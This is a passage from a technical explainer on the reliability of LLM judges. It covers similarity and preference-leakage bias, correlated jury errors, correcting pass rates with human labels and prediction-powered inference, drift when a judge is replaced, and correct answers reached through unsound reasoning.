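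For example, if two models are each 70% accurate on four-option questions, then by chance both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and both choose the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3%, for a total agreement of 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA, ignoring the probabilities, is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A value of 0 means no more overlap than independent models would have.

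Nine judges graded 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers gave the model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge, measured by CAPA. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all models, the average correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the graded model was 0.84.

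Part of this correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the graded model's accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 remained for the four largest judges and 0.60 to 0.65 for the five smaller ones. Larger judges also gave more weight to accuracy. Goel and colleagues measured accuracy on the multiple-choice version, so this control may not fully account for the quality of the free-text answers.

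Goel and colleagues call the result affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation also fits. A judge without a reference answer has to grade against its own idea of the correct answer, so two models that give the same wrong answer to a question will mark each other correct. That would raise the scores of similar models even if the judge had no preference for their style. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish causation, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it less capable.

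They also examined whether models are becoming more alike. They sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups, on both MMLU-Pro and a second set of hard tasks. If this continues, an evaluator who picks the most capable external judge will tend to get one whose mistakes overlap with those of other capable models. However, the data stop in early 2025, and comparing models of different strength gives only indirect evidence of how the field changes over time.

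### When the graded model learned from the judge

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one. If the existing model or a close relative later serves as the judge, it may reward habits that the new model picked up from the existing one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three "teacher" models then judged pairs of these "student" models against each other on two sets of chat questions.

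The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the win rates both judges give that student. If each judge gave its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge's student 40%, the score would be 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. The score detects only differences between two judges, so a score near zero could also mean that GPT-4o and Llama are biased in the same direction.

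The closer the relationship between teacher and judge, the larger the effect was. These scores are for the Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini judges or their relatives:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
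| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage also rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and it did not vanish below any threshold. Evaluators usually cannot check that share, because most developers do not disclose their training data. A judge from another company may therefore still be the graded model's teacher.

The bias seems to work through surface features. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to recognise their own students' answers, but a small text classifier could tell the three groups of students apart with 82% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. This suggests that leakage is a smaller problem when judges check a calculation than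 when they grade an explanation. However, the study measured preferences between chat answers, not verdicts on reasoning traces.

Li, Sun and colleagues tried several remedies on pairs of answers that people had already judged, with GPT-4 as the judge and one of its students among the competitors. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student than wrongly rejected it, a gap of 17.8 points before any remedy. Having GPT-4 reason before its verdict reduced the gap to 15.6 points. Paraphrasing the answers left it at 18.7, although rewriting had an effect in the other experiment. Calibration on held-out examples worked best, reducing the gap to 7.3.

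### Why a jury adds less than its size suggests

A majority vote among several judges should cancel out individual errors if those errors are independent. With five such judges, each right on 70% of traces, at least three are right with probability 10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 83.7%. But the same traces are often hard for several judges, so their errors are often not independent.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an audit mainly concerned with replacing one judge by another, use a beta-binomial model to account for this. It works in two stages:

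- Each item gets its own probability q that a vote on it is correct. This comes from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, with parameters α = ps and β = (1 − p)s. Here p is a single judge's average accuracy, s = 1/ρ − 1, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two votes.
- Given q, the votes on that item are independent, and the jury is right if most of them are correct.

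When ρ approaches 0, q is the same for every item and the ordinary calculation applies. When ρ approaches 1, q is close to 0 or 1 for every item, so all the votes on an item agree and extra votes add nothing.

For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, s is 0.429, α is 0.3 and β is 0.129. The probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 5.8%, 8.4% and 56.4%, so the majority vote is correct 70.6% of the time. Adding four judges to the first therefore raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The five votes are unanimous on 74% of items, compared with 17% if they were independent, and on almost a quarter of those unanimous items all five are wrong. Agreement within a jury is therefore poor evidence that the verdict is correct. At a correlation of 0.3, the jury's accuracy would still be only 74.4%.

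Yang and colleagues measured the correlation ρ by sampling the same judge repeatedly with some randomness in its output. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, ρ was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The beta-binomial model matched the observed jury accuracies on LLMBar with a median error of 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points for a model that assumes independence. The fit is close partly because Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the same votes.

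These correlations measure how consistently one model repeats itself. Juries made up of different models are a better test of whether models share errors. Yang and colleagues found that these mixed juries also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent, given each member's accuracy, but they report no correlation for them. All members used the same prompt, so the shared errors could come from the prompt, from similar training or from pairs that are hard to judge. A mixed jury can still be worth using if its members fail on different items, but checking whether they do requires labelled examples.

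### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

If human experts label some of the traces, an evaluator can estimate how often the judge errs and adjust its pass rate. Let θ be the true pass rate. The judge passes a share of the good traces equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the bad ones equal to 1 − specificity:

observed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives observed = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity, and therefore:

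θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed pass rate of 0.70, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the true pass rate is 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.667, so the observed rate is about three points too high.

An imperfect judge can overstate or understate a model's pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the true pass rate at which the error changes direction, (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 0.80 in this example. The observed rate is too high below this threshold, because the judge passes more bad traces than it fails good ones, and too low above it. The judge also shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.5.

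The correction needs enough labels because it divides by a number less than 1, which magnifies any error in the estimates. If the specificity of 0.80 comes from 50 flawed traces, its standard error is about 0.057. That uncertainty alone gives the corrected rate a margin of roughly five points either way, which is larger than the three-point correction. For a judge close to guessing, the divisor is close to zero and the method needs far more labels.

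A larger problem is that the judge's sensitivity and specificity can change with the model being graded. Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 0.60, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 on both. Its specificity is 0.90 on Model A but only 0.70 on Model B, because it shares more of B's mistakes.

- Model A's observed rate is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61.
- Model B's observed rate is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.69.

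An evaluator who pools the labels and uses the average specificity of 0.80 gets corrected rates of 0.547 and 0.653, which widens a false gap of 8 points to nearly 11. Gaps in specificity this large do occur. Tu and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the reasoning, it caught far more of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers than of DeepSeek-V3.1's.

High overall agreement gives little protection against shared errors. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can still have a bias of up to 10 points in either direction, so it could rank two models in the wrong order even if their true scores differ by almost 20 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and has a stratified version that lets them vary between groups of outputs. The stratified version helps if the groups separate outputs the judge grades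 well from those it grades badly. When comparing two models, it is safer to collect human labels separately for each.

### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference makes use of such labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Human experts label a small random sample of the graded model's traces, and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate has two parts:

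estimate = average verdict on the large sample + average of (human label − verdict) on the small sample

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 traces. On another 200 traces, experts pass 67% and the judge passes 71%, so the correction is −4 points and the corrected estimate is 66%. Errors the judge shares with the graded model do not bias this estimate if the experts notice them, because the small sample contains them at the same rate as the large one. The correction applies only to the average, so it does not fix the individual verdicts that a developer might use as training rewards.

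If verdicts and labels are only weakly related, the second part adds more noise than the large sample removes. A refined version therefore gives the verdicts less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, its estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

How much the verdicts help depends on r, their correlation with human labels. With an unlimited supply of verdicts, n human labels give an estimate as precise as n / (1 − r²) labels would without a judge. For example, 100 labels are equivalent to 133 if r is 0.5, and to 526 if r is 0.9. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass/fail scores, no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples.

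The saving depends on the graded model as well as the judge. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 gives these values:

| True pass rate of the graded model | Agreement with human labels | r² | Value of each human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 90% | 0.60 | 2.47 |
| 80% | 92% | 0.56 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 93.5% | 0.46 | 1.86 |
| 95% | 94.25% | 0.33 | 1.50 |

As the graded model improves, agreement rises but the verdicts become less useful. At a true pass rate of 95%, 5 traces in 100 are flawed. The judge fails 4 of them but also about 5 sound ones, so more than half of its failing verdicts are wrong.

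### The limit on the saving

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem covers the case where the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model succeeds (0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ true pass rate). Then r² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. An evaluator who would need 1,000 expert-graded proofs without the judge would still need at least 500 with it, no matter how many verdicts it supplies.

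Dorner and colleagues summarise the theorem's condition as a judge that is no more accurate than the graded model. For true-or-false questions this summary is exact, because the judge agrees with the labels as often as it answers the questions correctly. For proofs, the condition depends on how often the judge grades correctly, which can be higher or lower than how often it could write a correct proof itself. A judge that passed everything would agree with the labels exactly as often as the graded model succeeds, so the theorem applies to any judge that agrees with the labels no more often than one that passes everything.

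Because r is the same whether one counts passes or failures, the limit also holds for a graded model that mostly fails, if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than a judge that failed everything. A judge that agrees more often than that may still not save many labels. In the worked example from the first section, 80 of 100 traces were sound and the judge agreed with the experts on 84, slightly more than the 80 for a judge that passed everything, but each label would be worth only 1.23.

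The theorem assumes random sampling and pass/fail verdicts. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar factor-of-two limit, but only for prediction-powered inference and under a matching condition on calibrated probabilities. They also extend the result to judges that are better than the graded model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the graded model could make each label as useful as up to four labels without a judge.

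In their experiments, the upper bound stayed below two in almost every case. On MMLU with ordinary verdicts, the only exceptions were leading models of 2024 judging the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The bound was often well below two even when the judge was the stronger model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some graded models but never exceeded it. The earlier applications they review rarely gained more than 50%.

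Larger savings would be possible if judging were much easier than solving the task, or if there were enough data to train a specialised evaluator. Reference solutions may make judging that much easier for some proofs, though the olympiad results in the previous section suggest that they don't do so reliably. Dorner and colleagues also considered sampling separately from different groups of items, but for the strongest models this rarely improved on ordinary stratified sampling by more than a factor of two.

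## What happens when the judge is replaced

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels measures the accuracy of that judge only. If another model replaces it, the estimated sensitivity and specificity no longer apply, and the pass rate can change even though the graded traces are the same. The evaluator may not have chosen the replacement, because many judges are hosted on a provider's computers, and the provider updates and eventually retires them.

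When replacing the judge changes a benchmark's scores, the scores alone can't show why. The new judge may be more accurate, have different biases, or fail on a different part of the benchmark, or the software may parse its replies differently. Yang and colleagues call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity.

### What it takes to repeat an evaluation

To repeat a grading run, an evaluator needs the stored traces and four things about the judge:

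- The exact model version. A product name can refer to different models over time, so a dated version such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 is safer.
- The full prompt, with the criteria and any reference solution.
- The decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word. They include the temperature (how much randomness to allow), top-p (which excludes unlikely words) and the seed for the random numbers.
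- The parser, with its rule for replies that it can't read.

The evaluator controls the prompt and the parser, but a hosted service controls much of the rest. Zhang and Yang (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* that the service rejected any temperature or top-p setting when they used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as judges. They also note that even a dated version doesn't guarantee fixed weights (the numbers a model learns in training), because the provider can change the model it serves without notice. The weights of an open-weight model are public, so an evaluator can keep a copy and hold every item on the list constant.

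A judge can change its verdict even when its settings stay the same. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next word. Some verdicts that differ after an upgrade would therefore have differed without it. An evaluator has to run the old judge twice to separate this variation from the effect of the upgrade.

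The pass rate also depends on how the parser handles unreadable replies. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of judges on agent tasks, counted an item as a failure if the judge's reply was still unreadable after one retry. UK AISI's Inspect leaves items with unreadable replies unscored. If 3% of items have no readable reply and the judge passes 70% of the rest, the first rule gives a pass rate of 67.9% and the second gives 70%.

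Yang and colleagues had a more serious parser problem in their own work. They had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points between the first round and the last. But their software had counted first-round replies it could not parse as votes for answer A and had not stored them, so the team could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

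Researchers sometimes have to change judges partway through a study. The plan for *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* called for four judges, but an outage cut off access to Claude Opus 5.5 before anyone had read the verdicts on the coding tasks. The researchers based their main analysis of those tasks on the other three judges rather than present a substitute as Claude, and they acknowledged that this departed from their original rules. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) stress-tested judges on four benchmarks. On one of them, AgentHarm, Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often disagreed with its score, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 there instead. A comparison of Claude's results across the four benchmarks therefore mixes two judges.

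### Changes of origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang represent a judge's score for an item x as

score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the item on each criterion, such as soundness and novelty, and w holds the weight of each criterion. The offset b makes the judge more lenient or stricter overall, and g is an increasing function that turns the result into a score. A new version of the judge can change any of these.

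For example, suppose the old judge weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3. The last three columns show how three different replacements could change its scores.

| Item | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Offset up by 1 | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Nearly flat g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 2 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 7 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 7 |
| R | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7 |

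- Raising the offset is a change of origin. The order stays the same, so the remedy is calibration: the evaluator scores some items with both judges and works out a conversion.
- New weights produce a change of order. P and R had the same old score but now differ by 3 points, so no conversion of old scores can reproduce the new ones. The evaluator has to score the old items again with the new judge or keep the old judge.
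- A nearly flat g is a loss of resolution. The score no longer distinguishes the items, and Zhang and Yang recommend not using the new judge at all.

### Three upgrades on the same research proposals

To test which changes occur in practice, Zhang and Yang collected 348 machine learning research proposals derived from conference submissions, with soundness scores and verified defects from human reviewers. They set aside 48 proposals (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 unselected) as anchors, a fixed set for comparing versions. Three pairs of open-weight models, each an older and a newer version from the same family, then scored the unchanged texts using the same prompt and settings.

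They also preregistered the study, which tested the assumption that newer judges are stricter. Before each stage, they locked the prompts, settings and analysis code, which makes it harder to fit an analysis to the results. They logged 17 later amendments and say that none redefined a main measure after they had seen its result.

The shifts in the table are in standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the standardised gap between clean and flawed anchors.

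| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on the other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank correlation between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Change in the top-30% selection | 37% | 39% | 59% |

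The assumption failed, since two of the three new versions were clearly more lenient. A shift of 0.33 standard deviations is enough to matter for a benchmark. If scores were normally distributed and half the items passed before the upgrade, about 63% would pass after it.

Gemma's average score shifted only slightly, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest. Zhang and Yang classify this as a change of order. It was probably an improvement, because Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

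Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the 300 proposals outside the anchor set. At most 7% of proposals can rank above that score, so tie-breaking decides at least 23 of every 30 places in a top-30% selection. The 59% turnover in the selection is not far from the 70% that random selection would produce.

Part of the turnover is noise. When Zhang and Yang ran Mistral-Small 3.1 twice, 38% of its selection changed. In the same analysis, turnover between versions exceeded the average turnover within a version by 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. For Mistral, this implies a total turnover of about 34%, well below the headline 59%. The size of the turnover therefore depends heavily on how the calculation handles runs and ties. The 93% figure does not depend on this and is the stronger evidence of a failure.

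The failure was not visible in Mistral's written explanations. Every reply was readable and gave reasons specific to the proposal. When asked only to list defects, the new version found slightly more in flawed anchors than in clean ones (8.75 against 8.0), while the old version had found fewer in flawed anchors (11.7 against 12.5). An evaluator who spot-checked the explanations would probably have approved the new judge.

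The failure also depended on the prompt and the task. Changing the temperature made no difference, but rewording the same instructions reduced the share of anchors that received the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%. The same model used its scale normally on 48 pieces of Python code, half with a planted bug, though it was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor.

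### Testing a new version before using it

Differences in knowledge do not seem to explain the gaps between versions. Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes on each proposal, which narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant notes narrowed it at least as much. But the factual notes covered only about 5% of the defects that reviewers had identified, so notes written by experts might narrow the gap more.

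Calibration helped less than the model of scores would lead one to expect. A conversion can correct the average score while leaving most individual scores wrong. For Qwen, which Zhang and Yang class as mainly a change of origin, the best conversions fitted on 40 anchors cut the average error in predicting a new score only from 0.83 to 0.81 points. For Gemma, every conversion they tried gave larger errors than leaving the old scores unchanged.

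They propose a test of about 200 calls to run on human-checked anchors before a new judge scores anything important:

1. If more than half the anchors get the same score, or the separation between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30, don't use the new judge.
2. If the rank correlation between versions is lower than each version's correlation with its own repeat run, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
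3. If the versions disagree about which side of the pass mark an item falls on in more than 10% of cases, calibrate.

Taken literally, the second step flags all three upgrades. Scores from the two Qwen versions had a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.70 and 0.68 when each version repeated its own scoring. The cautious policy is therefore to rescore after any upgrade unless the test gives clear evidence that the order has held.

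Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two pairs of hosted models. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 more lenient than its V4 Flash, so they concluded that both pairs needed calibration. When they scored 220 further proposals with the GPT models, the shift was 0.73, and the two versions' pass/fail verdicts differed on 33% of the proposals, compared with 12.5% of the anchors. Calibration reduced the 33% to 19%. A small anchor set can therefore reveal a shift but may give a poor estimate of its size.

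These results are for proposals, not reasoning traces. Judging a proposal means weighing qualities such as soundness against novelty, and reasonable judges can weigh them differently. Whether a reasoning step follows from the previous one leaves less room for disagreement, so changing the judge's version may change the ranking of traces less, especially when the judge has a reference solution. The code task is closer to a reasoning check because a bug is either there or not. Qwen's two versions agreed well on it, with a rank correlation of 0.88 and no detectable shift in scores, but Mistral's scores shifted a lot, so having a definite answer doesn't guarantee stable scores.

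The sizes of the shifts should therefore not carry over to reasoning traces, but the same test can be used on them, with anchors that experts have marked as sound or flawed. The judge would need to give graded scores, because pass/fail verdicts produce too many ties to show whether the order has changed.

### Whether newer judges are more accurate

Replacing a judge might still be worth the disruption if the new one were reliably better. Yang and colleagues tested this with four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. The main comparison used three sets of answer pairs with human labels: LLMBar, PandaLM and a sample from Chatbot Arena. For each pair of adjacent sizes or releases, a paired test counted the items that one judge got right and the other got wrong.

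After correction for 18 comparisons, the only significant gains in accuracy came from replacing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B, on LLMBar (46.3% to 61.7%) and Chatbot Arena. None of the nine steps between MiniMax models was significant even without the correction, and none changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points. No judge was best on every dataset, and on PandaLM the largest Qwen3 model scored slightly lower than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%).

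These tests could easily miss a real gain of a point or two. They also don't show that the MiniMax releases are interchangeable, since two judges that are each 85% accurate can disagree on up to 30% of pairs. An evaluator who switches between them may get different verdicts on many items without any gain in accuracy.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

When a company monitors a product with a hosted judge and the average score falls, either the product got worse or the judge changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two by having the judge repeatedly score fixed items that people have already labelled. The labels and the items never change, so only a change in the judge can shift the average gap between its scores and the human ones. The method works as follows:

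1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor (200 in the main experiments). The monitor records the average gap, rescaled as g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2, with both scores between 0 and 1. Call this average q.
2. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor for every five new items.
3. To test for a stricter judge, the monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(q − g) after each anchor. The stake λ depends only on earlier results. A second total with the sign reversed tests for a more lenient judge.
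4. If the judge hasn't changed, each multiplier averages 1, and the probability that a total ever reaches M is at most 1/M. Five criteria and two directions give ten totals, so an alarm at 100 keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.
5. A separate monitor raises an alarm when the scores of new items fall. If an anchor alarm comes before this alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the method attributes the drop to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the drop to the system.

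For example, if a judge becomes stricter by 0.10, g falls by 0.05. With λ = 1, the total grows by about 5% per anchor and passes 100 after 95 anchors, or 475 new items. In practice the total fluctuates, so an alarm can come earlier or later.

The waiting period in step 5 is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new items, and the alarm for those scores may come first. Li made the judge stricter by changing Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompt, then ran 120 simulations with ratings of chat answers. Half of the simulations also included a real drop in quality. The method wrongly identified the system as the cause in 29 runs with a waiting period of 50 items, and in 10 runs with 300 items. On summaries, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect, it made no such errors with the 300-item period.

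Li also replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash to simulate an unannounced update. The new judge was slightly more lenient, and the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on chat answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, but a more lenient judge can't trigger an alarm for falling scores, so this is weak evidence that the method identifies the cause correctly. All the runs simulate the same swap, so they don't show how well the method would detect other changes.

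The common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every new score. On chat answers, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's method.

The method tracks an average, so it can miss a change in the order of the anchors. A judge that became stricter on weak items and more lenient on strong ones, as Gemma 4 did, might leave the average gap almost unchanged. Comparing the ranking of the anchors before and after, as Zhang and Yang do, would catch this.

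### Open-weight judges and hosted ones

An evaluator who keeps a copy of an open-weight judge avoids unannounced changes to it. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge, Qwen-3-32B, to grade reasoning traces from models that answer questions about images and videos. Qwen-3-32B runs on an ordinary laboratory's computers, so others can reproduce the grading without an outside service. On 300 sampled instances, the judge's estimate of answer accuracy was within one percentage point of the human experts' estimate, and the paper describes the differences on steps and criteria as small. Overall estimates can agree even when individual verdicts don't, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

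The judge in MM-THEBench compares each trace with human-checked reference steps, which makes its task easier. Without a reference, a model of this size can be much less accurate than the best judges. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues measured 67.8% accuracy for Qwen3-32B and 90.0% for GLM-5.1.

A weaker judge may be good enough for ranking models. *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark for models that use software tools, graded its results with both the open-weight QwQ-32B and the hosted GPT-4o. The scores differed slightly, but the rankings were consistent.

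A frozen judge may also fall behind the models it grades. *JudgeBench* assumes that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, every judge accepted more wrong answers when a stronger model had written the reasoning. According to Epoch AI, which tracks model capabilities, no model since GPT-4 has held the lead for much more than three months, so even today's strongest judge will probably soon have to grade models more capable than itself.

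Even a judge that is never replaced can become less accurate. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use "judge drift" for a fixed judge that loses agreement with human raters because the items it grades have changed. Li's anchors would not reveal this, since neither the judge nor the anchors have changed, so an evaluator would need fresh human labels on recent traces. Kleinkop and colleagues found that revising the judge's prompt can restore agreement, but a revised prompt can also shift the scores, so it needs the same checks as a new model.

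The choice of judge depends on what the scores are for. A frozen open-weight judge suits comparisons over several years, as long as regular human checks show that it can still grade the newest models. A stronger hosted judge suits hard proofs without reference solutions, where a weak judge would miss too many errors. An evaluator who stores the traces can use both. *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional intelligence, includes a tool that rescores saved results with a different judge without rerunning the graded models. Rescoring can still be expensive. In one part of *Beyond Leaderboards*, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as producing the work they graded.

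## What a pass/fail verdict discards

Even a well-chosen judge that never changes usually returns only "pass" or "fail" for each trace. An answer check does not cover the reasoning steps, and a pass/fail check of the reasoning records only whether the steps were good enough.

The three traces that reduce 16/64 show both losses. An answer check passes trace B, which cancels the sixes, and fails trace C, which divides by 16 as trace A does but miscalculates 64/16. Those results are a poor guide to how each method would do on other fractions. There are 360 fractions below 1 that have a two-digit numerator and denominator, no zeros, and a numerator whose last digit matches the denominator's first. Canceling the shared digit gives the right value for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Dividing by a common factor always gives the right value if the arithmetic is correct.

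A pass/fail reasoning check fails both B and C. The verdict doesn't show which is better, on which line each went wrong, or whether the cause was a slip in division or a method that almost never works.

### Right answers from unsound steps

Estimates of how often an answer check passes a trace like B range from about 1% to more than two-thirds of correct answers. They depend on the model and the task, and even more on what counts as a flaw.

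*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives one of the highest estimates of how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning. Advani collected 10,734 traces from three small models on school mathematics, science questions and questions that combine several facts. Three language models from 2024 marked each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Advani averaged the step scores for each trace and counted any trace below 0.8 as flawed. By this measure, the reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers, 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

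These percentages depend on the cut-off. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flawed traces and avoiding false alarms. At 0.8, a four-step trace with one wrong step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step trace with one wrong step scores exactly 0.80 and counts as sound. Both would count as sound at 0.7, and even a nine-step trace with one wrong step would count as flawed at 0.9.

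Judge errors could also explain part of the result. In Mittal and Arike's tests, o4-mini wrongly rejected 10.4% of sound steps. If a judge had the same chance of giving each sound step a zero, independently of the other steps, about 36% of entirely sound four-step traces would fall below 0.8, compared with 9% of sound five-step traces. Advani's three judges agreed fairly well on a sample of 500 steps (a kappa of 0.66), but they could still share the same mistakes.

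Advani describes the reasoning behind these answers as "fundamentally flawed", which is too strong for many of the errors. Among flawed steps sorted by hand, 60% of those written under ordinary prompting were calculation errors, which included wrong numbers and misapplied facts. A further 25% contained invented information, and 14% were invalid inferences. Many of the flaws may therefore be closer to C's slip than to B's false method.

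Some right answers don't follow from the steps. In Advani's opening example, a model works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and writes 12. The trace contains two mistakes that cancel out, since the multiplier should be 0.15 and 80 × 0.2 is 16. Advani mentions only the wrong multiplier. The model may have had the answer before it wrote the multiplication.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, call such a jump a miracle step. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding only correct final answers, then examined its correct answers to competition problems by hand. They found six kinds of unsound reasoning and illustrated one with the cancelled sixes.

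| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, and the solution turns out to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Pattern taken as proof | Tests n = 1, 2, 3 and concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working, with no justification | 21 |
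| Unproven assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the case in question happens to be | 18 |
| Error that doesn't matter | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model give only a final answer and collected the 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and for 63% of those with other flaws. This fits the idea that the model had memorised some answers in training, though Mang and colleagues say the link is only a correlation.

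Repeated attempts give a model more chances to reach a correct answer by luck or from memory. With 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model reached at least one correct answer on about 58% of the problems. On only 27% of them did it reach a correct answer with reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as sound.

Stronger models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning, but less often. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the small model's reasoning had been unsound every time it answered correctly. On these problems, GPT-5 gave 29 correct answers, 4 of them with unsound reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them with unsound reasoning. These problems were the most likely to cause this failure, so neither rate is typical.

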